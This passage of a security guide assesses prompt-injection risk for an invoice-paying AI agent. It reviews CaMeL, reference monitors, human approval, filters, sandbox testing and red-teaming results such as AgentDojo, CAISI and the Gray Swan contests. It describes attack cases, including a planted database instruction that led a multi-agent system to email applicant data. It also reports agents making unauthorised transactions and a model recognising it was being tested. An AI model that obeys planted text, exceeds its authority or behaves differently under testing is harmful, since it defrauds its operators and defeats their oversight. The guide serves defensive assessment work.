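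An agent whose tasks vary needs a planner. CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) is the most influential design that uses one, and it follows the "code, then execute" pattern. The privileged model receives the user's request and the tool descriptions and writes a short Python program. A special interpreter runs the program, calls the quarantined model when text needs processing, and records where every value came from. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks those records against the company's policies, which might, for example, forbid sending private data to anyone who is not allowed to read it.

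*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) defines the resulting guarantee, which is that untrusted data may determine which branch of the program runs but cannot add a branch. For example, if the program has one branch that sends a receipt and another that sends a reminder, a supplier's answer can decide which of them runs, but it cannot add one that sends the supplier list.

The guarantee costs completed tasks, partly because the planner has to write code that handles a tool's output before anyone has seen that output. Published figures for the cost vary widely:

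| Who measured it | Test | Without CaMeL | With CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL's developers, as Aljumaily and colleagues report | AgentDojo | 84% of tasks | 77% |
| Li and colleagues | AgentDojo, with Qwen3-max | 66.3% | 43.1% |
| Peters-Gill and colleagues | AssetOpsBench, average of five models | Baseline | 21.6 points lower |
| The same | AssetOpsBench, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 only | Baseline | 13.4 points lower |

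Li and colleagues were comparing CaMeL with their own system, so they had less reason than CaMeL's developers to tune it, and they also used different models. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that the loss in task completion tends to shrink as models improve, but even with two of 2026's strongest models it was well above the seven points in the original results. CaMeL is also slow, averaging 81.7 seconds on the 200 AgentDojo cases Li and colleagues ran, against 6.3 for an unprotected agent. But no AgentDojo attack succeeded against CaMeL with any of their four models.

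The guarantee also covers only a single agent. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each running CaMeL: one coordinated the work, one read a database, and one sent messages. They asked the system to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. An instruction planted in the database passed through the database agent and the coordinating agent as data, without affecting their programs. The coordinating agent then included it in its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

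The researchers fixed this by passing instructions and data between agents separately. In their tests, the average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and zero with the fix. The last two figures are close, but the flaw behind the difference is structural, and an attacker who knows about it can target it. If the company later connects the invoice agent to its contract-summarising agent, the assessor should check how the two exchange text, even if each is secure alone.

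### Enforcing policy outside the model

A less drastic method leaves the agent's loop as it is and puts a program called a reference monitor between the model and its tools. The monitor allows or refuses each tool call by fixed rules. Aljumaily and colleagues compared four monitors of increasing strictness. They first counted how many of 33 working attacks each monitor would let through, including attacks that disguise a forbidden value as a permitted one. They then ran real attacks on two small open-weight models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B, with 156 attempts for each pairing of model and monitor.

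| Monitor | What it checks | Let through, of 33 | Attacks that succeeded, smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 33 | 66% | 86% |
| Tool list | The tool's name | 27 | 42% | 67% |
| Simple argument checks | The arguments too | 18 | 10% | 21% |
| Hardened argument checks | The same, in code that withstands most disguises | 6 | 9% | 22% |
| Task-bound permissions | Only calls that the current task needs, with no confidential data going out | 1 | 1% | 8% |

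A rule that allows the agent to use the payment tool, with no further conditions, corresponds to the first monitor, which stopped few attacks. The simple and hardened checks did about equally well against the real models because those attacks did not disguise their values. A determined attacker would disguise them, so the assessor should ask who has tested the checking code.

The strictest monitor did not make the agents less useful. The larger model completed 99% of its ordinary tasks with or without it. The smaller model completed 71% with the monitor and 50% without it, because the monitor also blocked the model's own mistakes. In every attack that got past this monitor, planted text led the agent to put a false statement into a report it was allowed to write.

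These results somewhat overstate how well the monitor would work in practice. The researchers gave it the same list of authorised actions that they used to judge whether an attack had succeeded, and a company's list will have gaps. In their simulation of a hijacked model, average harm rose from 0.69 to 1.62 out of 10 when each rule had a one-in-five chance of being missing. They also did not test a leading model or an attacker who adapts to the monitor.

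A monitor can be more selective if it knows which data came from outside. Taint tracking marks untrusted text and everything derived from it. These marks are similar to the trust labels in the assessment, but software applies them while the agent runs. In the simulation by Aljumaily and colleagues, reading outside text marked the whole session, and even minor actions then needed a person's approval. With a hijacked model, this cut average harm from 0.69 to 0.26. When the tracking failed completely, harm returned to 0.69 but went no higher, because the monitor didn't depend on the tracking.

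Marking whole sessions would not help the invoice agent much, because it reads strangers' mail in every run and so every action would go to a clerk. It needs marks on individual values, as in CaMeL, so that a clerk reviews a payment only if its amount or payee came from the message and does not match the company's records.

Li and colleagues' ToolFence checks where individual values come from. A language model, given only the user's request and approved tool descriptions, first turns the request into a list of permissions. Each permission names a tool, the number of times the agent may use it, and the allowed source of each sensitive argument. For example, a payee might have to come from the user's words or from a particular file. A monitor then checks every call using fixed rules. If the agent needs a step that isn't on the list, a second, isolated model can grant it.

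On AgentDojo with Qwen3-max, ToolFence reduced the attack success rate from 21.2% to zero. The agent completed 64.3% of its ordinary tasks, two percentage points less than without protection, and took 1.6 times as long. In another test, switching off the checks on arguments raised the attack success rate from 5.1% to 24.0%.

ToolFence did much worse against attacks that spread planted text over several records and take many steps. With Qwen3-max, 29.4% of these attacks still succeeded, down from 76.3%. Li and colleagues attribute this partly to the second model, which can grant overly broad permissions when a malicious step looks like a necessary part of the work. The invoice agent can avoid this weakness by not using a second model. If a call is not on its list, the program refuses it and tells a clerk.

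Origin checks have the same limitation as the rule about addresses on file. In a separate test of 285 unauthorised calls, ToolFence's full set of checks let five through. All five came from one task, in which the user's own request gave the attacker's account number as a new landlord's, so the wrong number came from a permitted source.

Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents*, also derive permissions from each request, but the request can only narrow what the organisation has already granted. A misread request therefore cannot give the agent more than its standing permissions. In 306 trials, no unsafe action ran to completion. The system accepted some unsafe actions as drafts for review, at rates between 9% and 27%, and removing those drafts made the agent considerably less useful.

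Some products use a second language model as the monitor, and the assessor should not mistake these for fixed rules. In Ying, Wang and colleagues' *AgentVisor* (2026), an auditing model judges each tool call without seeing the untrusted text. Attack success fell to 0.65%, and ordinary performance dropped by an average of 1.45%, but the tests used only hand-written attacks. The design also has a gap because the agent may revise a rejected call once and run it without another audit.

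There is less evidence about which defences companies use in production than there is research on them. After the attacks on Copilot and Gemini, vendors mostly disclosed filters, confirmation prompts and restrictions on links. In September 2026, specialists from Amazon's cloud business and the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, published guidance for companies that already run agents. According to Help Net Security's *Your AI agent’s system prompt is not a security control*, they consider the most critical pattern for securing agents to be refusing every tool call that no rule permits. They suggest two existing policy engines, Cedar and Open Policy Agent, for applying such rules at scale. Their advice shows that suitable tools exist, but not how many companies use them this way.

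### Human approval

Some decisions need a person, because no rule can tell whether a plausible invoice is genuine. An approver can only judge what is on the screen, however, and the agent may have written part of it. The invoice agent's approval screen should show

- the payee's name, the account and the exact amount, taken from the payment system and not from the agent's description;
- the original invoice beside the purchase order;
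- any recent change to the supplier's bank details, with the name of the person who made it and how they verified it;
- which of the values came from outside text;
- the full content of anything the agent wants to send, with no part out of view.

The third item would have exposed the altered record behind the £80,000 fraud. The last item is harder than it sounds. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that even a vigilant user can miss data hidden in invisible characters, so software should remove those characters before anyone reviews the text. They also point out that checking an action by voice is much harder than checking it on a desktop screen.

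Approval must also apply only to the action that the person saw. Zhu and Wang's system computes a fingerprint of a high-risk action before review. If the agent later changes which record to delete, the fingerprint no longer matches and the action fails.

Approval fatigue is the tendency to approve requests without much thought after seeing many of them. Li and colleagues, citing a 2026 account by the AI company Anthropic, say that users accept the vast majority of permission prompts. Most prompts concern harmless actions, so this alone does not prove carelessness. But approvers rarely find anything wrong, which makes it difficult to stay alert. Aljumaily and colleagues mention interviews in which security analysts described burnout and the burden of checking alarms.

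Nobody seems to have measured how quickly fatigue sets in among people who supervise agents. Aljumaily and colleagues had to assume a rate for their simulation. Leaving out a further reduction for general workload, their reviewer catches a bad request with probability

h = 0.9 × 0.93ᵏ,

where k is the number of earlier attempts and requests. The reviewer catches 90% of bad requests at first, 44% after ten and 21% after twenty. Without a monitor, a hijacked agent that kept asking always got a severe action approved in the end. Even a reviewer who never tired let one through in 93% of cases, because each request was another chance for a mistake.

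When the software allowed one request per task and refused the rest, severe actions fell to 17% of cases. A limit of eight made little difference, with severe actions in 98% of cases. The exact figures depend on the assumed rate, but repeated requests weaken a human check whenever the reviewer sometimes makes mistakes.

The number of approval requests from harmless tasks also matters. The simulated agents with taint tracking made 0.57 requests per harmless task. At that rate, the invoice agent's 4,000 monthly messages would give clerks about 2,280 requests to decide. A better design would let the payment system release small payments that match a purchase order and send clerks only the exceptions. A nightly limit on exceptions would stop an attacker from flooding the clerks. The attacker could still use up the limit and delay genuine payments, but the company can recover more easily from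 a late payment than from a stolen one.

### Filters and detectors

Filters check text for planted instructions before the model reads it, and they are popular because a company can add one without changing the agent. They often do well in their developers' tests. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues bypassed twelve published defences. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although most had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. An assessor should therefore not treat an attack path as closed just because it has a filter, whatever rate the vendor quotes.

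Results also vary with the kind of attack. Li and colleagues tested PromptArmor, which uses an ordinary language model to clean incoming text. It reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 21.2% to 0.8%, but attacks that unfold over many steps still succeeded 60.3% of the time, down from 76.3%.

A filter can still be useful behind stronger controls. In the simulation by Aljumaily and colleagues, adding a detector and related measures to the strictest monitor cut the success rate of single attempts from about 4% to 0.3%. These additions made no difference once the attacker controlled the model, and the agent completed 4.5% fewer ordinary tasks. For the invoice agent, a filter might reduce the number of bad messages clerks handle, and its alerts could reveal an attack on the mailbox, but the list of open paths would stay the same.

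### The invoice agent after controls

Four of the 25 paths remain open. Removing the web tool and the saved notes closed 16, hiding the free-text fields closed three, and withdrawing the update tool closed two. The company also has to run the attachment tool without network access, because otherwise the tool might upload files, which would leave two more paths open.

The four remaining paths have the following limits.

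| Paths | Limits | Worst result before | Worst result now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message or attachment to payment | Verified account, unpaid balance of a purchase order, £5,000 a day without a clerk | Anyone receives any number of payments of up to £2,000 | A supplier with an open order receives up to £5,000 a day before it is due |
| Message or attachment to email | Fixed replies, filled in from the recipient's own records | An outsider receives all suppliers' details | A supplier receives a wrong answer about its own invoice |

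A stranger who emails a false invoice is now paid only if an employee has raised an order for them and a clerk has verified their account. A dishonest supplier could still be paid for goods it has not delivered, but the company knows who the supplier is and can ask for the money back.

The table is accurate only if the company enforces the limits outside the model. If the £5,000 total is only a sentence in the agent's instructions, a dishonest supplier could collect the full unpaid balance of its orders in one night, in payments of up to £2,000 each. The table also assumes that the clerks keep working as described. A false notice of new bank details now succeeds only if a clerk skips the phone call, which was already a risk before the company had an agent.

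### What the limits cost

One could object that an agent this limited is no longer worth having. The invoice agent can no longer access the web, keep a memory, write free-form email or update records. A program now chooses most of its steps, so it is hardly an agent. Clerks have to look up new suppliers, change bank details and deal with any invoice that does not match an order.

For this job, the objection is weak. Most of the work is reading 4,000 messages a month and matching them with orders, and the model still does that. The losses mainly affect rare tasks, or ones that a careful finance department would want a person to do anyway. If most invoices had no purchase order, the clerks would again be doing nearly all the work, so the company should check a sample of old invoices before it builds anything. It might conclude that suppliers could enter their invoices in an online form, which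 would need no AI.

The objection is much stronger for agents whose next step must depend on what they read. Li and colleagues give the example of a website that emails a login code and tells the user to enter it on another page. An agent that ignored all outside instructions could not log in. A coding assistant has the same problem with documentation. In the safest design that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues offer, the assistant would see only a strictly formatted list of functions from outside code, without explanations or examples. Many programmers would find such an assistant too limited. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents built on current models can offer reliable guarantees, and recommend building agents for specific applications instead.

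A company that still wants a broad agent can limit what the agent can reach. A coding assistant might be allowed to read anything on a machine that holds no passwords and cannot publish anything, with a developer reviewing its changes before they leave that machine. This doesn't prevent injection, and a reviewer may miss malicious code, but it keeps the attacker away from the company's live systems. If an agent must read anything, reach everything and act without review, the assessor cannot close any attack path, and the company would have to accept all the damage a successful injection could cause or refuse to approve the agent.

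## Testing the agent and reading the results

The written assessment of the invoice agent now lists four open paths, each with a limit on the harm, and 21 closed ones. To answer Shostack's fourth question, "Did we do a good job?", the assessor must first check whether the software matches the assessment. A developer may have left the web tool switched on, or typed £50,000 as the daily limit instead of £5,000.

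### Turning paths into test cases

A test case combines an ordinary task, text planted at one entry point, an action the agent must not take, and an automatic check for that action. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public contest in attacking agents, where the test cases had nearly the same parts. The harmful actions were chosen to be close to the agent's normal work. In one scenario, an agent that looks for urgent email marks a message about a contract deadline as read, and the user misses the deadline. The company should choose forbidden actions in the same way, because someone who attacks an invoice agent will probably want a payment.

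| Path | What the planted text is meant to achieve | Forbidden result | Automatic check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message to payment | Early payment of an invoice | A payment before the order's terms allow it | Compare payment dates with purchase orders |
| Attachment to payment | A different account number | A payment to an account that no clerk has verified | Compare payees with the verified accounts |
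| Message to email | Another supplier's bank details | An email with data from another supplier's record | Search outgoing mail for an invented value unique to each record |
| Attachment to email | A reply in the agent's own words | An email that matches none of the fixed replies | Compare outgoing mail with the templates |
| Attachment to an outside server (closed) | An upload of the invoice | Any connection from the attachment tool | Read the network log |

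The check should rely on what happened in the payment system and outgoing mail, never on the agent's summary of its work. In most of the contest's scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent's final answer also concealed it, and participants still managed this thousands of times. The check should also be independent of the controls. Aljumaily and colleagues compared each completed action with what the user's request authorised, without consulting the defences they were testing. If the invoice tests relied on the payment system to report broken rules, a mistake in a rule would go unnoticed.

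The assessor also has to decide before testing what counts as a successful attack. A false invoice that reaches a clerk's queue has not cost the company anything, but the clerk could approve it by mistake. The results should therefore list such cases separately, as Zhu and Wang do with drafts.

### A sandbox with the agent's own tools

The tests need a sandbox, an isolated copy of the system in which the agent's actions have no real effects. The copy should have the same model version, instructions, tools and permissions as the planned agent, and differ only in the systems behind the tools. The mailbox and database contain invented suppliers, the payment provider's test system moves no money, and the mail server stores messages without delivering them.

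The test payment system must enforce the same limits as the live one. The assessor should restore the starting state after each case. Otherwise, payments from earlier cases use up the £5,000 daily limit, and the next attack fails only because the limit has been reached.

The isolation itself needs checking. In July 2026, agents in one of OpenAI's cybersecurity tests attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the testing and safety report published with the model, describes stricter controls on training and evaluations after that incident. The invoice agent is much less capable, but a live payment key left in the test configuration would be enough for it to pay a real supplier.

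A developer's results for the model alone cannot replace this test of the whole agent. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment failed every time in 200 attempts. When the same model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the success rate had reached 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

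### Controls on, then off

The assessor should run every case first with the controls on, because that is the agent the company plans to use. If an attack fails, either the model ignored the planted text or a control stopped the action. Rerunning the case with the controls off, still in the sandbox, shows which happened. With the strictest monitor that Aljumaily and colleagues tested, the two models still attempted the attacker's action in 64% and 84% of cases, so the low success rates were almost entirely due to the monitor. An attack that fails even with the controls off provides no evidence about the controls.

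The assessor can test the payment limits more directly by replacing the model with a short script that returns whatever an attacker would want. For example, the script could request three payments of £1,900 to a supplier with a large open order. The third should wait for a clerk, because it would bring the day's total to £5,700. The script should then try exactly £2,000, a penny more, a negative amount and a foreign currency.

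The test should also run across midnight. If the daily total resets then, a hijacked agent could release £5,000 before midnight and another £5,000 after it. These tests need no statistics, because the payment system either holds the payment or releases it, and a single failure shows that the limit needs repair.

The assessor should measure how well the agent does ordinary work in the same sandbox. The company could run 200 old invoices with the names changed, and count how many the agent handles correctly, how many it passes to a clerk unnecessarily and how many it gets wrong. The checks for forbidden actions should stay on during these runs, because agents also exceed their authority when nobody is attacking them. When OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on workplace tasks with ambiguous instructions and complex permissions, the rate of unauthorised transactions was 6.8%, or 4.3% when the model had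 instructions about when to ask for the user's approval.

### How AgentDojo works

A company can base this kind of test on AgentDojo, an open-source framework from ETH Zurich, a Swiss university. Several results on defences come from this benchmark. It has four simulated environments (an office workspace, travel booking, the messaging program Slack and banking), each with its own tools. Aljumaily and colleagues report that it contains 97 tasks and 629 security cases.

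1. The agent receives a harmless task from its user, which might be to pay a bill.
2. One of the tools returns data that contains an attack. The attack is meant to make the agent carry out a second, malicious task.
3. The agent continues until it finishes.
4. The framework checks the simulated environment to see which of the two tasks the agent completed.

AgentDojo measures both an agent's usefulness and its resistance to attack. Inspect Evals' *AgentDojo* is a version that a company can install and run, and it includes extensions by the US government.

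The same runs can produce different success rates under different scoring rules. In the human contest that *The Attacker Moves Second* reports, an attack counted only if the agent completed both the user's task and the attacker's. The paper's automated attacks had to achieve only the attacker's task. Suppose the invoice agent pays a fraudster, then crashes before finishing the real invoices. The stricter rule would count that attack as a failure even though the money is gone, so the looser rule is the right one for a registration test.

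The company can use AgentDojo to compare models and as a pattern for its own test cases. But AgentDojo doesn't include the company's supplier database, fixed replies or payment limits, so a good score doesn't show that the invoice agent is safe.

### The US government's test of January 2025

The best-known use of AgentDojo shows how much a result depends on who wrote the attacks. In January 2025, the US body now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, published *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*. The paper tested agents running on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the most resistant models on AgentDojo. It reports that the strongest attack included with the framework succeeded 11% of the time.

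CAISI's staff and specialists from the UK AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks for this model. They developed the attacks on a random selection of the workspace tasks and tested them on others they had held back. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three environments, so an attacker may not need to know much about the system an agent works in.

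CAISI also looked at five malicious tasks separately. The mildest was to send a harmless email to a stranger. The most elaborate was to steal the user's five largest files, delete the originals and demand a ransom. Attacks succeeded 57% of the time on average, but the rate varied widely by task. Stealing large amounts of data succeeded less often than average, but CAISI argues that a company should still take it seriously because of the damage it could do. Downloading and running a malicious program was both severe and easy to bring about.

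When CAISI tried each attack 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, at least one of the 25 would practically always succeed. The lower figure suggests that nearly every attempt failed on some tasks. For example, the average would be exactly 80% if attacks always succeeded eventually on four out of five tasks and never on the fifth. Reporting only an average across the invoice agent's paths would hide the same kind of difference, so the assessor needs to report a result for each path.

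Companies no longer deploy Claude 3.5 Sonnet much, and neither 11% nor 81% is a good estimate for a current agent. The method still applies, because a rate measured with old attacks can be several times too low.

### The public competitions

CAISI's new attacks came from a small team. The security company Gray Swan ran two large red-teaming competitions, in which the public attacked agents for prize money. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) covers the contest held in March and April 2025, and Dziemian and colleagues report the later one.

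| | Contest of spring 2025 | Contest reported in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41, of which 37 count in the results |
| Attacks | Direct and indirect | Indirect only |
| What counts as success | The agent broke one of its policies | In most scenarios, the agent took the harmful action and its answer concealed this |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | About 272,000 |
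| Successes | Over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Successes per attempt | 3.4% | 3.2% |

In 2025, participants got every model to break its policies in every kind of scenario. Indirect attacks succeeded 27.1% of the time and direct attacks 5.7%. For forbidden actions, the category closest to a fraudulent payment, the rates were 36.8% for indirect attacks and 4.2% for direct ones. These figures are higher than 3.4% because the paper counts successes per user session, and one session can contain many attempts.

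The organisers also selected 4,700 successful attacks and ran them against 19 models. With one query, the models broke their policies in 20% to 60% of the scenarios. With ten, the figure was close to 100% for most models.

In the later contest, success rates per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants still succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios, and against Gemini in all of them. Successes rose steadily with the number of attempts, so the participants had not run out of attacks when the contest ended. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* concludes that such comparisons can help organisations choose a model, because the models differed sharply and the more capable ones were not always more resistant.

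The rule about concealment makes these rates too low for the invoice agent. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in roughly 16% of attempts, but only about 53% of those cases also met the other conditions, including concealment, which gives a rate of about 8.5%. The assessor should use the 16% figure, because the invoice agent works at night and the payment system releases small payments before anyone reads a summary, so concealing them makes no difference.

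Other rules made the attacks easier than they would be in practice. Participants saw the whole conversation before they wrote the planted text, and they knew which action to aim for. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their results as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. They did not study attackers who adapt to the agent's responses over several turns.

### Figures in system cards

Reports on the same model can give different success rates and all be correct, because they count different attacks. In the contest, 0.5% of all attempts on Claude Opus 4.5, including those by beginners, succeeded. When Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 attacks that had already beaten at least one model, 2.5% of them worked on Opus 4.5. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives a rate of 4.7% for a single "very strong" attack in another Gray Swan benchmark.

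More recent models do considerably better. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes Anthropic's July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5. On Gray Swan's benchmark for indirect injection, attacks on Opus 5 had a 0.2% chance of succeeding with one attempt and 2.0% within 15, compared with 0.5% and 5.5% for the previous model, Opus 4.8. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* adds that no attack on Opus 5 as a browser agent succeeded in 129 test scenarios.

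In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect attacks by its automated attacker, counted per query, so 0.21% succeeded. OpenAI also used an automated attacker of this kind to train the model, so an unfamiliar attacker may succeed more often. On 1,810 attacks from Gray Swan's contests, the estimated chance of at least one success within 15 attempts was 8.5% per scenario.

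Safeguards around the model can matter more than the model itself. VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* reports that Opus 4.8 was hijacked in 31.5% of attempts with its safeguards off and 0.5% with them on.

| Model and setting | Success rate | Counted over | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7%, 33.6%, 63% | 1, 10 and 100 attempts | Gray Swan benchmark, strong attacks |
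| Claude Opus 4.8, browser, safeguards off | 31.5% | One attempt | 129 browser environments |
| The same, safeguards on | 0.5% | One attempt | The same |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2%, 2.0% | 1 attempt, and within 15 | Gray Swan benchmark for indirect injection |
| Claude Opus 5, browser | 0% | 129 scenarios | Browser tests |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.21% | One query | OpenAI's automated attacker |
| GPT-6 Astra, safeguards on | 8.5% | Within 15 attempts, per scenario | 1,810 fixed attacks from contests |

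Opus 5 may well be more resistant to attack than Astra, at 2.0% against 8.5% in the table, but the size of the difference is uncertain. The older model GPT-5.6 Sol got 20.0% within 15 attempts in the results that Schneier on Security quotes and 27.0% in OpenAI's card, so the two companies must have used different attacks, settings or versions of the model.

For the invoice agent, the assessor should look up the card for the exact model version and check whether each rate is per attempt or per scenario, whether the attacks were fixed, and whether the safeguards were on, because a rate is of little use without those details.

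### From a success rate to a yearly risk

A success rate per message matters to the finance director mainly because of how many hostile messages arrive. The formula for k independent attempts with success rate p, 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, also gives the yearly risk. If one in 1,000 of the invoice agent's 48,000 messages a year is hostile, it meets 48 attacks. At a success rate of 1%, the chance that at least one works is

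1 − 0.99⁴⁸ ≈ 38%.

The result depends heavily on both numbers. The second column below assumes that one message in 1,000 is hostile, and the third assumes one in 100.

| Success rate per hostile message | Yearly chance with 48 | Yearly chance with 480 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5% | 38% |
| 0.2% | 9% | 62% |
| 1% | 38% | 99% |
| 5% | 91% | Almost 100% |

These are the chances that the model follows planted text at least once, not the chances that the company loses money. The company should count attempts by suppliers separately from attempts by strangers, because only suppliers with an open order can use the remaining payment paths.

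Suppose the company runs 300 attack trials and none succeeds. The true success rate could still be close to 1%, because at that rate the chance of 300 failed attacks in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The company can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 1%. As a rule of thumb, the 95% upper bound after n trials without a success is 3/n. For the 129 browser scenarios in which no attack on Opus 5 succeeded, the bound is about 2.3%.

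Running 300 trials without a successful attack is therefore compatible with a 38% chance that an attack works within a year. With 48 hostile messages a year, the success rate must be below about 0.11% to keep that chance below 5%, and the company would need about 2,800 trials without a success to show that the rate is that low. Few finance departments will run so many, which is one more reason to rely on limits that a script can test.

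The bound is also valid only if the trials resemble real attacks and are independent. Running one planted text 300 times shows how well that text works but very little about how well others would. Running each text only once can miss an attack that works some of the time. Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the models they had originally beaten and found that many did not work reliably. If an attack works half the time, a single run misses it half the time, but five runs all miss it only 3% of the time. Testing 60 different texts five times each is much better than testing one text 300 times, though the company should base its bound on the 60 texts, which gives about 5%.

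### Attackers who learn

The formula can overstate the risk when attempts are not independent, as results for Claude Opus 4.5 show. A success rate of 4.7% per attempt would give 38% after ten independent attempts and 99% after 100, but The Decoder reports 33.6% and 63%. One likely reason is that some scenarios are harder than others. If an attack has a 2% chance of success per attempt in half of all scenarios and no chance in the rest, the average is 1%. After 100 attempts, the attacker would have succeeded in only about 43% of scenarios, whereas the formula gives 63% for a uniform 1% rate.

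An attacker who learns from failures can do much better than the formula. If pᵢ is the chance that attempt i succeeds after all the earlier ones have failed, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₖ).

If, hypothetically, an attempt's chance of success starts at 0.1% and doubles after each failure, the attacker has a 72% chance of succeeding within ten attempts, compared with 1% if the chance stays at 0.1%. Nobody knows how quickly real attackers improve, but CAISI raised its attack success rate from 11% to 81% by writing attacks for one model.

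The invoice agent gives attackers some feedback. A supplier can see whether a payment arrived, and which fixed reply the agent sends reveals something about how the model classified the message. Attackers can also practise on the same commercial model through their own account, where failed attempts cost very little and the company never sees them. A low number of suspicious messages in the mailbox is therefore weak evidence that nobody is preparing an attack.

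The company can include some of this learning in its own test by letting testers adapt their attacks. Two testers could spend several days attacking the agent, with full access to its design. They would develop attacks on one set of invoices with the controls off, then try the ones that work on different invoices with the controls on. The results should include how long the testers had and how many attempts they made, since finding no successful attack in an hour is much weaker evidence than finding none in a week.

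### Misleading passes

An agent can get a perfect score on a fixed list of attacks without any real resistance to prompt injection. Along with their test environment, Dziemian and colleagues published 95 attacks that had worked on Qwen, an open-weight model, but on none of the closed models. Publishing only these attacks was a sensible precaution against misuse, but it makes the list nearly useless for testing an agent built on one of those closed models. A company that runs that test should expect close to zero successful attacks.

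Test results depend on where the attacks came from. None of the attacks that beat Qwen3 VL worked on Claude Opus 4.5, while the 44 attacks that beat Opus 4.5 worked on the other models at rates of 44% to 81%. An assessor who buys a test from a vendor should therefore ask which models its attacks have beaten, and when. Attack lists also go out of date. OpenAI has dropped two of its older prompt-injection tests because recent models score almost perfectly on them. *The Attacker Moves Second* showed the same problem in published defences by using adaptive attacks on twelve of them.

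A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Forkast reports that Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found signs that GPT-6 Astra recognised it was being tested in 41.1% of samples at high reasoning effort. Those samples did not come from tests like the invoice one, and recognising a test does not prove that a model changed its behaviour. But OpenAI lists evaluation awareness among the limits of its alignment results and warns that finding no failures in its tests doesn't establish reliability elsewhere.

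The assessor can make the sandbox harder to recognise. Suppliers called "Test Company 1", round amounts and an otherwise empty mailbox look artificial, so the company should copy the variety of its real mail and place routine messages around the planted ones. A very capable model may still recognise the sandbox. The scripted tests of the payment limits avoid this problem because they don't involve a model.

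Sometimes an attack fails because the model never received it. For example, the attachment tool might drop the part of a document that contains the planted text, while a slightly different file would get through. The assessor can check for this by reading the complete input to the model from each run. Established tests can also be faulty, and CAISI fixed several bugs in AgentDojo's standard scenarios before using them.

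Finally, an agent that refuses everything passes every attack test. If the invoice agent sent all 4,000 monthly messages to the clerks, its attack success rate would be zero, but it would do no useful work. Less extreme cases are harder to notice. A stricter instruction might reduce successful attacks from 3% to 1% but raise the share of genuine invoices sent to clerks unnecessarily from 5% to 40%. On 4,000 invoices a month, that is 1,400 more for clerks to check, and tired clerks approve things they shouldn't. Zhu and Wang list the unnecessary refusal of harmless tasks among the threats to their own system. Attack results should therefore always appear next to the results for ordinary invoices, from the same version of the agent with the same controls on.

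## Making the decision and writing the register entry

After the tests, somebody has to decide whether the invoice agent may run. The register entry records that decision and the facts behind it. Administrators need the entry to enforce the decision, and anyone who later investigates a wrong payment will want to know who accepted the risk and what they knew at the time.

### The fields of the entry

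Every field should have somebody, or some program, that uses it.

| Field | What it contains | Who uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | One named employee, and a deputy | Anyone with a question or a complaint about the agent |
| Purpose and forbidden uses | The agent's job in a sentence or two, and what it must never do | Testers, and staff who want to give the agent more work |
| Identity | The accounts and keys that belong to the agent | The systems that let agents connect |
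| Model and version | The exact version, its host, and whether the provider may replace it | Whoever checks that the running agent is the one the company tested |
| Tools and versions | Every tool, with the limits on its arguments | The program that allows or refuses tool calls |
| Entry points | Every source of text, with its trust label | Developers who want to connect another source |
| Ranked paths | The open injection paths and the worst result of each | The person who accepts the risk |
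| Controls | Each control, the paths it limits and the system that enforces it | Developers, who might otherwise remove one |
| Test results | Dates, versions, numbers of attempts, and failures | The next assessor |
| Residual risk | The worst remaining result, and who accepted it | Managers and auditors |
| Conditions | What has to happen for the approval to stay valid | The people who have to do it |
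| Shut-off procedure | Who can stop the agent, and how | Whoever is on duty at night |
| Expiry date | When access ends unless someone renews it | The same program that checks tool calls |

For the second field, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend clear objectives with explicit "do-not-do" rules, and constraints the agent cannot override. For each forbidden use, the assessor should name the control, other than the agent's instructions, that prevents it.

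The residual risk should be a figure wherever possible, because "low" means different things to a clerk and a finance director. For payments, the figure depends on how long a theft could go unnoticed as well as on the daily limit. If the payment system releases at most d pounds in any 24 hours without a clerk, and h hours pass between a clerk's checks, the most an attacker can take is

L = d × ⌈h/24⌉,

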